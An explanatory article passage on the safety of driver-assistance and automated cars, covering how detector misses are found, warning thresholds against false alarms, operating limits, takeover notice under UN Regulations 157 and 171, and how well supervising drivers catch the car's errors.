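Another method is to compare a detector's outputs on images that should produce the same result. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) did this with successive frames, and with the left and right images of a stereo camera. If the detector found a car in one image but not in the matching place in the other, their software flagged a possible miss. A classifier then used details such as the size of the bounding box and its overlap with other boxes to separate real misses from matching errors.

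After training only on scenes from a video game, the classifier reached an average precision of up to 0.94 on a public set of road recordings. A score of 1 would mean that it ranked every real miss above every false one. But the score covers only the possible misses that the comparison found.

This method would work for the truck in the earlier invented example, whose score kept crossing the threshold from one frame to the next. It would not help with a truck that scored 0.001 in every frame from both cameras, because the answers would agree. A network has no separate record of what is on the road to compare with its output. If neither the network nor its monitor responds to the truck, the computer is in much the same state as on an empty road.

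People also find misses harder to notice than false detections. Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that test drivers can easily report false detections, because the car often stops or swerves for them. A miss may produce no unusual behaviour until it is too late.

### Missed failures against false alarms

All these monitors produce a score, so engineers have to decide how high it must be before the driver gets a warning. In an invented example, a driver comes up behind five stopped vehicles a day and her car misses one in 1,000, or about two a year. A monitor scores each approach. The scores follow a bell curve, and misses score on average two standard deviations higher than vehicles the car handles safely.

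| Warning threshold, in standard deviations above a safe approach | Misses that get a warning | Silent misses | False alarms per year | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 2 or 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 41 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 289 | 0.5% |

With the highest threshold, the driver gets few false alarms but no warning of most misses. With the lowest, she gets a false alarm on most days and will probably stop responding to the alarms. A better monitor would improve every row, but false alarms would still be a problem because misses are rare. Tesla has to make a similar choice for its software that recognises poor visibility.

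The car itself could also act on the score, for example by easing off the accelerator until the score falls. A false alarm would then delay the trip by a second or two instead of making the driver a little less willing to respond to later warnings. The slowing would have to be gentle enough not to cause trouble for the traffic behind, so it would give the driver more time to look but might not stop the car.

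### Limits on where and when the car drives

If a car will not drive itself in certain places or conditions, its driver doesn't have to judge whether it can handle them. A limit to mapped roads is the easiest to enforce, because the car can compare its position with the map. The maker then has to predict how the car will behave. It must judge whether its tests were a fair sample of what happens on those roads, and roadworks can make that judgement out of date overnight.

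Limiting use by weather is harder, because fog may arrive halfway through a trip. Somebody has to forecast it, or the car has to recognise it in time. In the Merriman simulator experiment, the car offered to take over even in glare. The researchers designed it this way so that drivers had to make every decision themselves, and they doubted that real cars would always recognise unsafe conditions.

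A limit can still prevent many errors while ruling out little driving. In the earlier invented example, fog accounted for a third of the car's serious errors. Not using the car in fog would prevent those errors and reduce the distance driven by only 0.5 per cent.

### Notice before handing over

At Level 3, the car has to predict when it will reach its limits, because the driver may be reading. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to alert the driver when she needs to take over. If she doesn't respond, the car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop.

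Drivers can use the time that an early warning gives them. In an experiment with 26 drivers, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* found that those occupied with another task, such as reading a newspaper, took significantly longer to resume control than those monitoring the system. Without time pressure, drivers also took much longer than earlier studies had reported. A simulator study summarised in SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* found that longer notice improves drivers' awareness of the situation.

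To give the driver longer notice of a hazard, the car has to detect it from further away. At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in ten seconds, which is beyond the range of both radar (250 metres) and lidar (200 metres) in Schoettle's 2017 comparison. The car can give ten seconds' notice of the end of a motorway because the map shows it. It may not detect a stopped truck that early, so it has to be able to brake without the driver's help. If it never detects the truck, it won't ask the driver to take over.

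Driving examiners may eventually have to test how people use such systems. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors try a Level 3 system in real traffic jams, with a hidden person simulating the automation. The assessors thought aloud as they supervised it and responded to requests to take over. A licence test could check that a driver responds properly to a request, but cases in which the car makes no request are harder.

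Nobody inside a driverless car has to predict what it will do. The company has to predict how often its cars will make serious errors over millions of kilometres. This is easier because it can estimate an error rate without knowing which truck its cars will fail to detect, just as an insurer can price fire cover without knowing whose house will burn. Police officers, other road users and remote assistants still have to predict what individual cars will do.

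### What the rules require at Level 2

The rule for supervised driving leaves much more to the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines "system boundaries" as the measurable limits within which a maker has designed its system to help. The car "shall aim to" detect these boundaries, wording the regulation uses for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. If the car detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must immediately notify the driver and stop assisting in a controllable way. If it detects a boundary ahead, it must notify the driver "with appropriate lead time".

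If the car can't detect a boundary, the maker has to explain to the approval authority why this does not make the system unsafe. The maker also has to give drivers free, plain-language information about the system's capabilities, limitations and boundaries, but this information doesn't have to cover which boundaries the car can't detect. A driver could therefore learn that her car is not meant for fog without learning whether it will warn her when fog arrives. The regulation also acknowledges that neither the rule nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand this material.

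The approval file should contain the missing information, but drivers may not be able to see it. The Dutch regulator, for example, sealed the safety review for a Regulation 171 approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In September 2026, Popa expected a vote on EU-wide approval in October.

The regulation is more exact about monitoring the driver. Above 10 km/h, the car must tell her to look at the road once she has looked away for five seconds. It must intensify that request within three more seconds and, within another five, tell her to take control. If she still doesn't respond, it must start slowing to a stop within ten seconds of the intensified request, which is at most 18 seconds after she looked away. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in the first five seconds, so a driver who looked away that far from the stopped truck would reach it just as the first request was due.

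These checks also can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is waiting for the car to act, as most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

The rule is still changing. The United Nations (2025) notified countries of amendments to it. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists proposals from April 2026 to change the paragraphs on system boundaries and on detecting a disengaged driver.

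### With or without a supervisor

Regulation 171 relies on the supervising driver to make up for the car's limits, including that it may not follow every country's traffic rules. There is good evidence that drivers can do this. They usually cancelled the false braking that NHTSA investigated in Teslas, and the agency identified no collisions. In Tempe, an attentive safety driver could have stopped the Uber car in time. The experiments on pictures also suggest that people and networks make mostly different errors, so a watchful driver should be able to see much of what the car misses.

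The driver could feel the false braking, and the woman in Tempe was in plain view for several seconds, so neither case required the driver to foresee an error. Drivers have more difficulty when the car does nothing and they have to decide whether to keep waiting. The best evidence against relying on the driver comes from the Swedish test track, where drivers who were watching the road still waited too long.

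The low crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars is the best evidence that cars can be safe without people predicting what they will do. But those cars have lidar and radar and drive only in certain areas. A camera-only car that can be used on any road might crash far more often if its driver stopped supervising it, so Waymo's record doesn't show that such a car would be safe.

How much a supervising driver adds depends on how often the car errs and how many of its errors she catches. Suppose a car makes a serious error every 10,000 kilometres and its driver catches 95 per cent of them, so she misses one every 200,000 kilometres. The maker then improves the car until it errs only once every 100,000 kilometres. The driver now sees so few errors that she relaxes and catches only 60 per cent, so she misses one every 250,000 kilometres. The car makes 90 per cent fewer errors, but the driver misses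 only 20 per cent fewer.

UNECE also warns that a better system is likely to make its driver supervise it less. A trained safety driver is therefore easiest to justify in a test vehicle, where errors are still frequent enough to keep her alert and nobody yet knows the error rate. For the improved car and its driver to be ten times as safe as the old car and its driver, she would still have to catch 95 per cent of the car's errors, even though she would see one only every 100,000 kilometres, or about every seven years at 15,000 kilometres a year.
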